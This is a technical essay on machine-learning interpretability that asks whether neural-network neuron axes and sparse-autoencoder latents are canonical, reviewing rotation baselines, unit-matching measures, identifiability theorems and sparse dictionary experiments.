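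Counting single units is the right way to test whether the axes are special, but it makes a low score ambiguous when there is no rotated copy to compare with. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a rotation can make every neuron respond to several features while the features' directions stay at right angles. A layer might therefore score badly because of superposition, meaning that it represents more features than it has dimensions, or just because its features are tilted away from the axes.

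A less obvious problem is that the score counts each concept only once. If many of the 256 blends respond to the same few common things, the number of distinct concepts drops even though each of those blends matches a concept. Reporting the total number of matching coordinates as well would show how much of the 80% came from this repetition.

AlexNet with batch normalisation was 50.5% accurate, compared with about 50.0% for the ordinary version, but its conv5 layer had significantly fewer distinct detectors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation "whitens" the activations, which lets training rotate a layer's axes more easily. This explanation isn't quite right, because batch normalisation leaves the correlations between units in place, and the ReLU still distinguishes the units' axes from other directions.

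The cause is unclear, but the measurement matters for the argument in the 2015 thread. Both versions of AlexNet apply a ReLU to each unit and are about equally accurate, yet one has far more units that people can name. A nonlinearity may be part of why units are interpretable, but it evidently doesn't determine how interpretable they are.

The number of units also affects the score. Zhou and colleagues built a version of AlexNet with 768 units in conv5 instead of 256, and it detected many more concepts with nearly the same accuracy. Increasing the number to 1,024 or 2,048 added little. Comparing the scores of two different networks is therefore risky. A rotation avoids this problem because it keeps the network, the images and the number of coordinates the same.

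### Recent evidence from language models

Text has no pixels to label, so researchers usually score a language model's neurons by how well their activity can be described in words. A second language model reads excerpts that activate a neuron and writes a short description. The score measures how well a model given only this description predicts the neuron's activations on other text. Running the same procedure on random directions would be the natural equivalent of Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

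Nobody appears to have published that comparison for feed-forward neurons in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work uses other baselines. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) scored 100 neurons from each of several transformers by classification accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Neurons in an ordinary transformer scored 56.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 61%. Making the layers much wider raised this to 66.7%. Also limiting how many neurons in those wider layers can be active at once raised it to 86.6%.

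Guessing is a weak baseline, because a random direction would probably beat it too. A rotation would be a more informative test in the sparse transformer, where one that destroyed all meaning could lower the score by more than 36 points. In the ordinary transformer, such a rotation could lower the score by only 6.5 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise with 100 neurons.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many neurons a task needs. It looked for circuits, which are small sets of coordinates that preserve a model's behaviour when every other coordinate is held at its average value. The task was to choose the right verb form, for example "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of feed-forward neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the feed-forward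 blocks' output coordinates. With a better method for choosing neurons, about 200 reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly.

Each output coordinate is a weighted sum of neurons, so this comparison resembles a test of units against mixtures. Arora and colleagues suspect that the neurons do better because a nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. But the weights are trained rather than random, and there are far fewer output coordinates than neurons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the axes.

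A neuron can also be useful to a circuit without having a single meaning. One neuron in the 17th layer has a very clear meaning, since it responds to plural nouns in several languages. But another, in the 30th layer, is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative for plural forms in other languages.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons with the features of transcoders, which are separate networks that learn to imitate a feed-forward layer using only a few active features at a time. Nothing forces these features to match the layer's neurons. Yet in the late layers of the models studied, a substantial fraction of the active features matched a single neuron with a cosine above 0.7 in both their input and output directions. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would typically have a cosine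 of about 0.02. This is strong evidence that neurons are real parts of the layer's computation, but they don't have to correspond to concepts that people can name.

De Varda and colleagues tested whether a feature can be read from a small subset of coordinates in the residual stream, where no nonlinearity applies. In every model, the read-outs depended on fewer coordinates with the original axes than with randomly rotated ones. This is another way in which the original axes are special, but a read-out that uses few coordinates can still combine several that mean nothing individually.

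### Comparisons with random directions

The most direct test of explanation scores in a language model comes from Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They scored 150 coordinates of the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and 150 random directions. For each one, GPT-4 read five excerpts that strongly activated it and described what it responded to. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the activations on five other strongly activating excerpts and five random ones, each 64 tokens long. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

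The coordinates of the residual stream were no easier to explain than random directions, as we would expect from its algebra. This result also suggests that the special axes Adam creates aren't very meaningful. But the model is tiny by current standards, and a comparison of 150 directions could miss a small advantage. A difference is more likely for feed-forward neurons because of their nonlinearity, but Cunningham and colleagues report those scores only in a graph.

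In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran a more careful version of the 2013 experiment on Google's language model BERT. They used the coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer computes for a sentence. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random.

| What chose the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Average sentences fitting the pattern |
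|---|---|---|---|
| A single coordinate | 25 | 80% | 6.8 |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 6.9 |
| Chance | 29 | 14% | 5.1 |

The random sets show that the annotators didn't just imagine the patterns. But random directions produced them as often as coordinates did. Szegedy and colleagues had reported the same for images. With so few sets, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. It also examined coordinates that don't come straight out of a nonlinearity, so its result may not apply to feed-forward neurons.

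Bolukbasi and colleagues then tried other collections of text. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated coordinate 221 most were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they were about events on particular dates, and among sentences from novels, they were about people taking things out of coats and briefcases. On average, a coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Their main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences near each other, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction within one region are then likely to resemble each other, whether or not the direction means anything elsewhere.

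### Why the score alone isn't enough

Even a high explanation score is hard to interpret without a random baseline. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method on GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or higher, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) later described all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Its descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people.

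Llama's higher scores don't show that its neurons are much more meaningful than GPT-2's, because Choi and colleagues also improved the method. They generated 25 descriptions for each neuron and kept the best, and they trained a model specifically to predict activations from descriptions. The same improvements might raise the scores of random directions too. Nor does a high score show that the underlying network has learned anything, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar scores for sparse autoencoders on trained and randomised models.

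Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that are easy to explain. They started from a random direction, then repeatedly generated a description and adjusted the direction to fit it better. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) recount in *Automated Interpretability* that the resulting directions in one layer had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Neurons are therefore far from the most explainable directions available, but this doesn't show that random directions match neurons, because the search changed the directions specifically to increase their scores.

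The missing experiment would apply a random rotation to feed-forward activations after the nonlinearity, then score the original neurons and the resulting blends with the same procedure. The neurons would probably score higher. Cunningham and colleagues found that features with skewed, heavy-tailed activations tend to score slightly higher, and blending thousands of neurons makes activations less skewed and heavy-tailed. Choi and colleagues put the cost of their method at about $0.046 per neuron, so scoring 1,000 random directions would cost about $46.

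## Testing whether separately trained networks find the same axes

"Canonical" has a second sense, which concerns several networks instead of one. If the problem determines a layer's axes, networks trained from different random weights should all learn the same axes, though the order and scale of the units may differ.

A network can depend on its axes without sharing them with any other network. Suppose two networks must output x₁ + x₂, and each has one layer of four ReLU units. Network A uses the pre-activations x₁, −x₁, x₂ and −x₂. Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, it can rebuild both inputs and add them. Network B uses a, −a, b and −b, where

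a = 2x₁ − x₂
b = 2x₂ − x₁

Since a + b = x₁ + x₂, the two networks give the same output for every input, but no unit in A is a rescaled copy of a unit in B.

Networks A and B both pass the canonicality test. A ReLU unit bends the output along the line where its pre-activation crosses zero. In both networks, these bends cancel in pairs. After a random rotation of the pre-activations, all four lines are different, so the bends no longer cancel and no output weights can give exactly x₁ + x₂.

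### Measures that ignore the axes

Most common measures for comparing two networks can't detect whether they share axes. Linear CKA, a popular measure, uses only the dot products between a layer's activations for each pair of inputs. Rotating the activations leaves these dot products unchanged, so the score is the same for the network's own axes as for any rotated ones. Other measures are also unaffected by transformations beyond rotation.

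| Measure | What it compares | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | The most strongly correlated weighted sums of units | Any invertible matrix |
| Linear regression without a penalty | How well one network's units jointly predict the other's | Any invertible matrix applied to the predicting network |
| Linear CKA | Dot products between inputs | Rotations and uniform rescaling |
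| Procrustes distance, on normalised data | The distance that remains after the best rotation | Rotations and uniform rescaling |
| Unit matching by correlation | Individual units | Reordering and positive rescaling of single units |

These measures can disagree even on questions they can be used to answer. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt compared BERT models trained from different random seeds. Under a weighted version of CCA, a model's seventh layer was closer to every other layer of that model than to the seventh layer of a model trained from another seed. CKA gave a more sensible ordering but was insensitive to large changes. Ding and colleagues had to delete 97% of the last layer's principal components (its main directions of variation) before the CKA difference exceeded the difference between seeds. By then, the accuracy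 of a linear read-out at classifying sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

Two runs can therefore have a high CKA or CCA score even if their axes are unrelated. To test the second sense of "canonical", we need a measure that changes when we rotate one network's activations.

### Matching units

To compute the simplest such measure, researchers run the same inputs through both networks and calculate the correlation between every unit in one and every unit in the other. They then pair the units one to one so that the average correlation between paired units is as high as possible. Two layers of 64 units each can be paired in about 10⁸⁹ ways, but standard algorithms find the best pairing quickly.

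One-to-one pairing requires layers of equal size. Matching every unit to its best partner, even if another unit already has that partner, removes this requirement but can produce absurd results. Suppose layer X has three units, layer Y has three others that are uncorrelated with them, and layer Z has copies of all six. X and Y then both match Z perfectly, although they have nothing in common with each other.

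Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, solved this by letting units split their matches. If the layers have N and M units, each unit in the first has a share of 1/N to distribute, and each unit in the second must receive 1/M in total. With r_ij for the correlation between units i and j, and P_ij for the share that i gives to j, the score is

the largest possible value of Σ P_ij r_ij

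In the example, each unit in X has a share of 1/3, but its copy in Z has a share of only 1/6. Half of each X unit's share therefore has to go to uncorrelated units, so the score is 0.5. The soft-matching distance uses the same shares but minimises the squared distance between the units' responses. For layers of equal size, both versions reduce to one-to-one matching.

The score needs a baseline. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and have equal variance, the pre-activations x₁ and 2x₁ − x₂ have a correlation of 0.89, even though networks A and B share no axes. Any weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ has a correlation of at least 0.71 with one of A's four units, because every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them. In layers with hundreds of units, the baseline is lower but still above zero.

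### Rotating one network gradually

As a baseline, Khosla and Williams rotated one network in the same pair and left the other alone. They drew a random rotation Q, applied a fraction of it to the first network's units, as Zhou and colleagues had done to AlexNet, and measured how well the two networks matched. If the two sets of axes are unrelated, the original axes should match no better than random ones, so rotating them shouldn't change the match on average. If training leads both networks to similar axes, the match should fall as the rotation increases.

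The match fell gradually between two copies of ResNet20, an image network, trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, in both an early and a late convolutional layer. It also fell gradually between ResNet20 and a different architecture, VGG16, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 kinds of object. The paper shows the scores only in graphs and concludes that the axes are similar "though obviously not identical".

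Some of the fall may occur because rotation changes how the values are distributed, even if the two networks learned nothing in common. If a layer's values come straight out of a ReLU, many are zero and a few are large. Blending dozens of such units gives values closer to a bell curve, which may correlate less well with the other network's skewed values. Repeating the rotation on untrained networks, as de Varda and colleagues did with language models, would show how much of the fall comes from training.

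Soft matching, unlike Network Dissection, needs no list of concepts. Khosla and Williams point out that most hidden units have no identifiable meaning, though networks still rely on them. Agreement between runs is evidence that something other than chance determined the axes, but two networks could agree perfectly on units that people can't interpret.

### Brains and networks

The same question arises about brains, since a neuroscientist who names a "face cell" also relies on a particular set of axes. Khosla and Williams compared four image networks with brain scans of four people, who each saw the same 1,000 photographs three times. Linear regression ranked the networks similarly for all three visual pathways studied. With soft matching, the networks fitted the pathway associated with object recognition better than the other two, which makes sense because they were trained to recognise objects.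 Convolutional networks fitted this pathway better than transformers did. But the scanner measures voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons, so the study didn't compare single cells with single units.

In a later conference abstract, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported that axes were consistent between people, between networks with different architectures and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also found that the shared axes had practical advantages, such as needing fewer active neurons and less wiring to later areas. The abstract gives the direction of the effect but no scores to show its size.

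In a companion experiment, reported in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 100 AlexNets and 80 Myrtle CNNs on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs each. An extra term in the training objective pushed one layer of each network either towards the axes of a reference network or away from them. For every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference axes were more accurate than those pushed away (20 networks per comparison, p < 0.0001). The difference was greater in deeper layers.

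This is weaker evidence than it appears. If the reference network was already trained, copying its units gives the new network information about how to solve the task, even if other axes would have worked equally well. Pushing a layer away from useful units may also damage it in ways that a rotation wouldn't. A third group, trained without the extra term, would show whether the difference came from helping one group or harming the other. Repeating the experiment with the reference network's axes randomly rotated would test whether the axes themselves mattered.

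### Wider networks don't match better

Brown and colleagues rotated and retrained a network, and they also compared units across separate runs. They trained pairs of ResNet20s with different starting weights and orders of the training data, then found the best one-to-one matching between the units in each layer. They repeated this with increasingly wide versions, up to 32 times the original width.

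The average correlation between matched units stayed nearly constant across the whole range of widths. In theory, the match should become perfect as width grows, because random differences between starting weights average out in an infinitely wide network. The average correlation was also lower between two trained networks than between two untrained ones at every width except the narrowest. Brown and colleagues concluded that networks don't converge to a unique basis.

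This casts doubt on an earlier argument that wide networks are nearly identical up to the order of their units. That argument relied on averaging the weights of two trained networks. The average usually performs badly, but for wide networks on CIFAR-10, it performs almost as well as either network if the units of one are first reordered to match the other. Brown and colleagues found that widening the networks reduced the damage from averaging even without reordering. It also reduced the damage from averaging a trained network with a random one. Wide networks apparently tolerate noise in their weights, so the success of averaging is weaker evidence of shared units than it seemed.

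Units matched better when the two networks shared their early blocks. The researchers trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a new network, froze them, and trained the rest from new random weights. Copying only two blocks significantly raised the correlation between matched units, both in ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) on CIFAR-10 and in an image transformer on ImageNet. These networks have residual connections, which may carry the axes of the early blocks forward to the later ones.

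Copying the blocks made a difference, so the axes depend partly on which early blocks a network has, and not on the task alone. Two networks that start with the same early blocks are more likely to continue in the same way.

### How the two results fit together

Both groups studied ResNet20 and matched its units by correlation, but they reached different conclusions because they measured different things. Khosla and Williams measured how much a rotation lowers the match, and found evidence for convergent axes. Brown and colleagues measured how high the match is, and found evidence against a unique basis.

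A high correlation between two networks' units does not by itself show that the networks have found the same axes. The units of untrained networks may correlate well because they all respond to simple properties of an image, such as its brightness. Training could lower the correlation by making the units' responses more specialised. Rotating an untrained layer with Gaussian weights before its ReLU gives another random layer of the same kind. The rotated layer matches a second network equally well on average, so the high correlation does not depend on the choice of axes.

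In a made-up example, the best match between two untrained layers averages 0.5 before and after a rotation, while the best match between two trained layers averages 0.4 before and 0.25 after. The untrained layers match better, but only the trained layers have related axes, because only their match gets worse after the rotation. Their axes aren't the same, though, since 0.4 is far from 1.

An average also doesn't show how much the match varies between units. The average correlation would be 0.4 if four units in ten had perfect partners and the rest had none, or if every unit had a partner with a correlation of 0.4. In the first case, a researcher could call some units canonical and others not.

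Units can also fail to match when two networks represent exactly the same features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, give the example of one network with a separate unit for each feature and another whose units each blend three features equally. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a unit for one feature has a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with a blend that includes that feature. If each unit in both networks blends two features equally, but the pairs differ between the networks, two units that share one feature have a correlation of 0.5.

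They also trained pairs of small networks, identical except for their random seeds, to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 units. The two networks in a pair distributed the features they shared differently over their units, and almost no unit had a match above 0.5. We therefore can't tell from low unit matching whether two networks learned different features or arranged the same ones differently. Longon and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to try to distinguish these cases.

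### What the outputs determine

A theorem describes how much freedom remains when two models make identical predictions. It concerns models that compute a vector f(x) for the input and a vector g(y) for each possible answer, and then set

p(y | x) proportional to exp(f(x)ᵀ g(y))

Language models and many image classifiers work this way. A language model's answers are the possible next tokens. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues restate a version of the theorem that Roeder and colleagues published in 2021.

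As with any compensated mixing, replacing f(x) with A f(x) and g(y) with (Aᵀ)⁻¹ g(y) leaves the predictions unchanged. The theorem adds that, under one condition, this is the only freedom left. To see why, pick a reference answer y₀ and subtract its log-probability from that of another answer y:

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)ᵀ (g(y) − g(y₀))

If a second model with vectors f′ and g′ makes the same predictions, the right-hand side must be the same for both. Suppose f(x) has k coordinates. Choose k answers whose difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) all point in independent directions, and make them the columns of a matrix L. The second model's difference vectors for the same answers form L′. Then

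Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x)

so f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ f′(x). One fixed matrix therefore converts the second model's representation into the first's for every input.

The theorem requires the vectors f(x) and g(y) to vary in all k dimensions, which takes at least k + 1 possible answers. GPT-2 has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and a representation of around a thousand dimensions. A classifier with ten classes has enough only if its last representation has at most nine coordinates. The theorem covers only the last representation, and Nielsen and colleagues describe similar results for earlier layers as an open problem.

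Identical predictions therefore determine the last layer's representation only up to an invertible matrix. The proposer's test applies this kind of transformation, so we can't tell from the outputs which axes are right.

### When predictions are only close

Separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen and colleagues proved that even when two models' predictions are arbitrarily close, there may be no linear map that comes close to converting one model's representation into the other's. They measured the closeness of predictions with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

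Their construction works because confident models give wrong answers very little probability. We can picture the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as arrows around a circle, with the images of each class clustered near its arrow. One model might put trucks between cars and ships, and another between cars and horses. If the arrows are long, both models give "truck" nearly all the probability for a picture of a truck. They rank "ship" and "horse" differently, but both probabilities are tiny, so the KL divergence is tiny too. A matrix generally can't rearrange the clusters around the circle.

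In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the arrows from 3 to 18 without changing the representations of the inputs. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average CCA correlation between the two representations stayed at 0.001 or less. This correlation would be 1 if a matrix could convert one representation into the other.

They saw something similar in two networks trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations. The networks had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but arranged some of the classes differently, and their average CCA correlation was only 0.55. But the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, which isn't small. The example shows that equally good models can have different representations, but it's weak evidence that this happens in practice when models make nearly identical predictions.

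Nielsen and colleagues also defined a stricter distance, which compares the log-probabilities of unlikely answers as well as likely ones. If two models are close enough by this distance, their representations must be similar up to a linear map. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations. This doesn't conflict with Brown and colleagues, who matched individual units and found no improvement with width, because networks can become more alike up to a linear map without their axes becoming more alike.

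### An assumption that fixes the axes

Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers axes from data by assuming that the sources behind the data are independent. Suppose two independent sources each have mean 0 and variance 1, and we observe only two unknown mixtures of them. Whitening the mixtures undoes the mixing except for a rotation. ICA then looks for the rotation that makes the two coordinates independent.

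Recovering the original sources is impossible if both are Gaussian, because the data then form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, as Gaussian starting weights do. The rotated coordinates are as independent as the original sources, so no amount of data is enough to identify the original pair.

Now suppose each source is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The data lie on the four corners of a square, so we can see how it is turned. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the coordinates are

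u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2
v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

The coordinates u and v are still uncorrelated, but they aren't independent, because v is never zero when u is. Only the original axes make the coordinates independent, though the sources can be swapped or their signs changed. The sources' original scales also can't be recovered, because doubling a source and halving its weight gives the same mixture.

Kurtosis gives a practical way to find these axes. If both sources have kurtosis K, a blend at angle θ has kurtosis

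3 + (K − 3)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

In the example K is 1, and the kurtosis rises to 2 at 45 degrees. It is furthest from the Gaussian value of 3 when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, where each coordinate contains just one source. For Gaussian sources K is 3, so the kurtosis is 3 at every angle and can't be used to choose one. Some other distributions also have a kurtosis of 3, but ICA can separate those using other statistics. ICA works with any number of independent sources, provided that at most one is Gaussian and there are at least as many mixtures as sources.

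Different researchers who applied ICA to a layer's activations would get the same axes, even if someone rotated the layer first. But those axes depend on the data and on ICA's assumption that features are independent, and the network's own units may not lie along them. The features of photographs also aren't independent, since whiskers usually appear with cats. Longon and colleagues instead assume that only a few features are present in any one input. If the mixing also satisfies a technical condition, this assumption can determine the features, except for their order and sign, even when there are more features than units.

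### When a hard task fixes the axes

The nonlinearity can also fix the axes if the task requires it. Networks A and B could use different units because their task, adding two numbers, required no bends. Suppose the task is instead to output ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), and a network has only two ReLU units. The output bends where x₁ = 0 and where x₂ = 0, so the network needs one unit for each bend, and its axes are fixed up to order and positive scale. With two extra units, the network could add bends that cancel, and those units could point in any direction.

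Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a general version of this in *Contravariance Theory*. Suppose an affine map (a matrix plus a constant shift) converts one network's pre-activations into the other's at two neighbouring layers. Then every unit in the earlier layer whose bend affects the next layer must have a matching unit in the other network. If the task requires at least m such units and the layer has d units, at least m/d of the layer's units match. For example, if a task requires at least 32 such units, at least half the units in a 64-unit layer match.

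The theorem doesn't make CKA or CCA valid tests of shared axes, because it requires agreement on both sides of a nonlinearity, and a high score at a single layer gives no information about axes. Another theorem by Yamins and Nayebi starts from agreement at the last layer alone and works backwards, but it assumes the networks have no redundant units. They leave it to future work to check whether trained networks and brains meet this assumption.

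The evidence suggests that most separately trained networks don't find even approximately the same axes. Yamins and Nayebi reproduce a 2025 result by Thobani and colleagues, who compared networks similar to AlexNet trained from different random seeds. A linear map converted one network's activations into another's fairly well before each nonlinearity but much less well after it. If the networks' units had been the same except for their order and positive scaling, the agreement would have persisted after the ReLU.

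This also helps explain Brown and colleagues' results. Widening a layer 32 times raises d without necessarily raising m, so the guaranteed fraction may fall to 1/32 of what it was. Training left the units less well matched than before at every width except the narrowest, where networks have the fewest spare units.

Yamins and Nayebi find that, in transformers, the argument fixes the axes of the feed-forward units but not those of the residual stream. The residual streams of two transformers could therefore differ only by a rotation and still share no axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* found something close to this in small transformers trained from different seeds.

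## Applying the test to sparse-autoencoder features

Two transformers whose residual streams differ by a rotation could still represent the same features along different directions. Interpretability researchers often look for such directions by training a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations. We can also run the canonicality test on the autoencoder's latents, but mixing them harms something other than the network's accuracy.

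### More features than units

Researchers use sparse autoencoders because of superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here x is the layer's list of n numbers, each f is the direction of one feature, and the matching a is how strongly that feature is present. For any one input, almost all the a's are zero.

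Suppose a layer has two numbers and represents three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

whiskers: (1, 0)
wheels: (−0.5, 0.87)
windows: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can recover a feature by taking a weighted sum of the two numbers, with the feature's direction as the weights, and applying a ReLU. If only whiskers are present, x is (1, 0). The three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the ReLU turns into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If whiskers and wheels are both present, x is (0.5, 0.87) and the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half strength. Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. Three features also can't each have their own unit when there are only two units, however strongly the nonlinearity privileges the axes.

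Random feature directions interfere much less in large layers. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, has 2,304 coordinates, so two random directions in it typically have a cosine of about 0.02. If 50 features with random directions are active at strength 1, a read-out of some other feature picks up interference of about 0.15, which is easy to distinguish from the signal of 1 from an active feature.

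### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

A sparse autoencoder turns the activations x into a list of latents z, then tries to rebuild x from them:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)
x̂ = Dz + d

E is the encoder matrix, D is the decoder matrix, and b and d are lists of constants. Each column of D is the direction for one latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) uses a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder with 16,384 latents, about 43 of which are active at a time on average.

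To train one, researchers run the language model on a lot of text, record the activations, and adjust E, D, b and d to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first part is the reconstruction error and the second is an L1 penalty with strength λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy x perfectly with two latents for each coordinate, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁), or in countless other ways. Researchers fix the length of every decoder column at 1. Otherwise training could halve all the latents and double all the columns, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

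A TopK autoencoder uses a rule instead of a penalty. It keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero.

### Rotating the activations changes nothing essential

Suppose someone rotates the layer's activations by Q before training the autoencoder. We can rotate the encoder and decoder to match, replacing E with EQᵀ, D with QD and d with Qd. The latents and the reconstruction become

ReLU(EQᵀQx + b) = ReLU(Ex + b) = z
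QDz + Qd = Qx̂

Every latent keeps its value, so the penalty is the same. The reconstruction error is also the same, because ‖Qx − Qx̂‖ = ‖x − x̂‖. The decoder columns still have length 1. So for every autoencoder on the original activations, there is an equally good one on the rotated activations whose latents respond to the same inputs.

The neuron axes therefore don't define the latents, since the loss doesn't favour those directions over any others. In practice, a rotation might still affect which latents training finds, because researchers usually train autoencoders with Adam. Mixing the neurons can't show whether the latents are special, so the test has to mix the latents themselves.

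### Mixing the latents

Suppose an autoencoder has 16,384 latents, and for some input 50 of them are active, each with a value of 1. If we multiply the list of latent values, z, by a random rotation R and the decoder by Rᵀ to compensate, the output doesn't change, as with any compensated mixing. A language model that receives the reconstruction in place of its own activations therefore makes the same predictions as before the rotation. If performance means the language model's accuracy, the latents fail the canonicality test.

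The list of latents looks very different, though. A rotation preserves its squared length of 50 but spreads it over 16,384 numbers, so each has a typical size of √(50/16,384), or about 0.055. These numbers follow a bell curve, and the average absolute value of such numbers is about 0.80 times their typical size. The sum of absolute values is therefore about

16,384 × 0.80 × 0.055 ≈ 720

| | Before mixing | After mixing |
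|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | x̂ | x̂ |
| Squared length of the list | 50 | 50 |
| Sum of absolute values | 50 | About 720 |
| Non-zero latents | 50 | Practically all 16,384 |
| Largest value | 1 | About 0.2 |

Mixing makes the L1 penalty 14 times larger, whereas a permutation leaves the sum of the latents' absolute values at 50. About half of the mixed latents are negative, which an encoder ending in a ReLU cannot output. A TopK rule would do no better, because the 50 largest mixed latents contain only about 3% of the squared length.

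Mixing does reduce sparsity, but sparsity matters here only because the researcher put it into the training objective.

### Do the latents pass by construction?

An obvious objection to this version of the test is that the encoder and decoder were trained to keep the sum of absolute values small, so a random mixture is almost certain to increase it. The same would happen with an autoencoder trained on random noise. The language model also doesn't need z to be sparse, because its next layer receives x, not z.

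*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, a forum discussion, makes the related argument that an autoencoder's latents might be features of the dataset instead of the model. The autoencoder solves a compression task that a researcher has set, and its solution may not resemble what the network does.

However, sparsity is a hypothesis about the data, and it can be false. For example, mixing a "blue" latent and a "square" latent by 45 degrees replaces them with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. If only one of the original latents is active, at strength 1, the sparsity penalty (the sum of absolute values) rises from 1 to 1.41. If both are active at strength 1, it falls from 2 to 1.41. Mixing this pair therefore reduces the average penalty if more than about 41% of the inputs with at least one of the properties have both. Separate latents are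 the sparser description only if the two properties usually occur apart, which depends on the data and not on the researcher's choice of loss.

If the hypothesis is true, it can even determine the latents uniquely. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, a position paper by Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), adapts a theorem that gives conditions for this. Suppose every activation is an exact weighted sum of at most k of the decoder's directions, and two different lists of weights with at most k non-zero entries never give the same activation. Then, with enough suitable data, any two decoders that meet these conditions are identical except for the order and scale of their directions, so no mixture of the latents could replace them.

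The theorem's guarantee relies on a number of activations equal to k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents. For 16,384 latents and k = 50, that is about 10²⁹⁴ activations. Less data may well be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee anything for a real autoencoder.

Training may also fail to find the unique answer. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance, where 100% is a perfect reconstruction and 0% is no better than always predicting the average. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the TopK autoencoder recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered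 between 7% and 9%.

Song and colleagues also got a good result from a TopK autoencoder, on activations made from 16 known directions in eight dimensions. After the best one-to-one matching, the average cosine between learned and true directions was 0.97, compared with 0.63 for an autoencoder with an L1 penalty. The L1 autoencoder did hardly better than chance, since 16 random directions in eight dimensions would score roughly 0.6. In both studies, the TopK autoencoder had the right number of latents and the right k, or close to it, but nobody knows either number for a real language model.

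Still, if real activations have one correct sparse description and training finds it, separate autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same latents. This prediction of the hypothesis isn't guaranteed by construction.

### Changing the dictionary size

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature divides into simpler ones). They tested completeness and atomicity with eight autoencoders of 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small.

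One test of completeness is to move single latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and check whether the reconstruction improves. Between the two smallest autoencoders, adding a latent usually improved the reconstruction if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7. Of the larger one's 1,536 latents, 657 met this condition. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller autoencoder was therefore missing some of the information in the larger one, not just representing it more coarsely.

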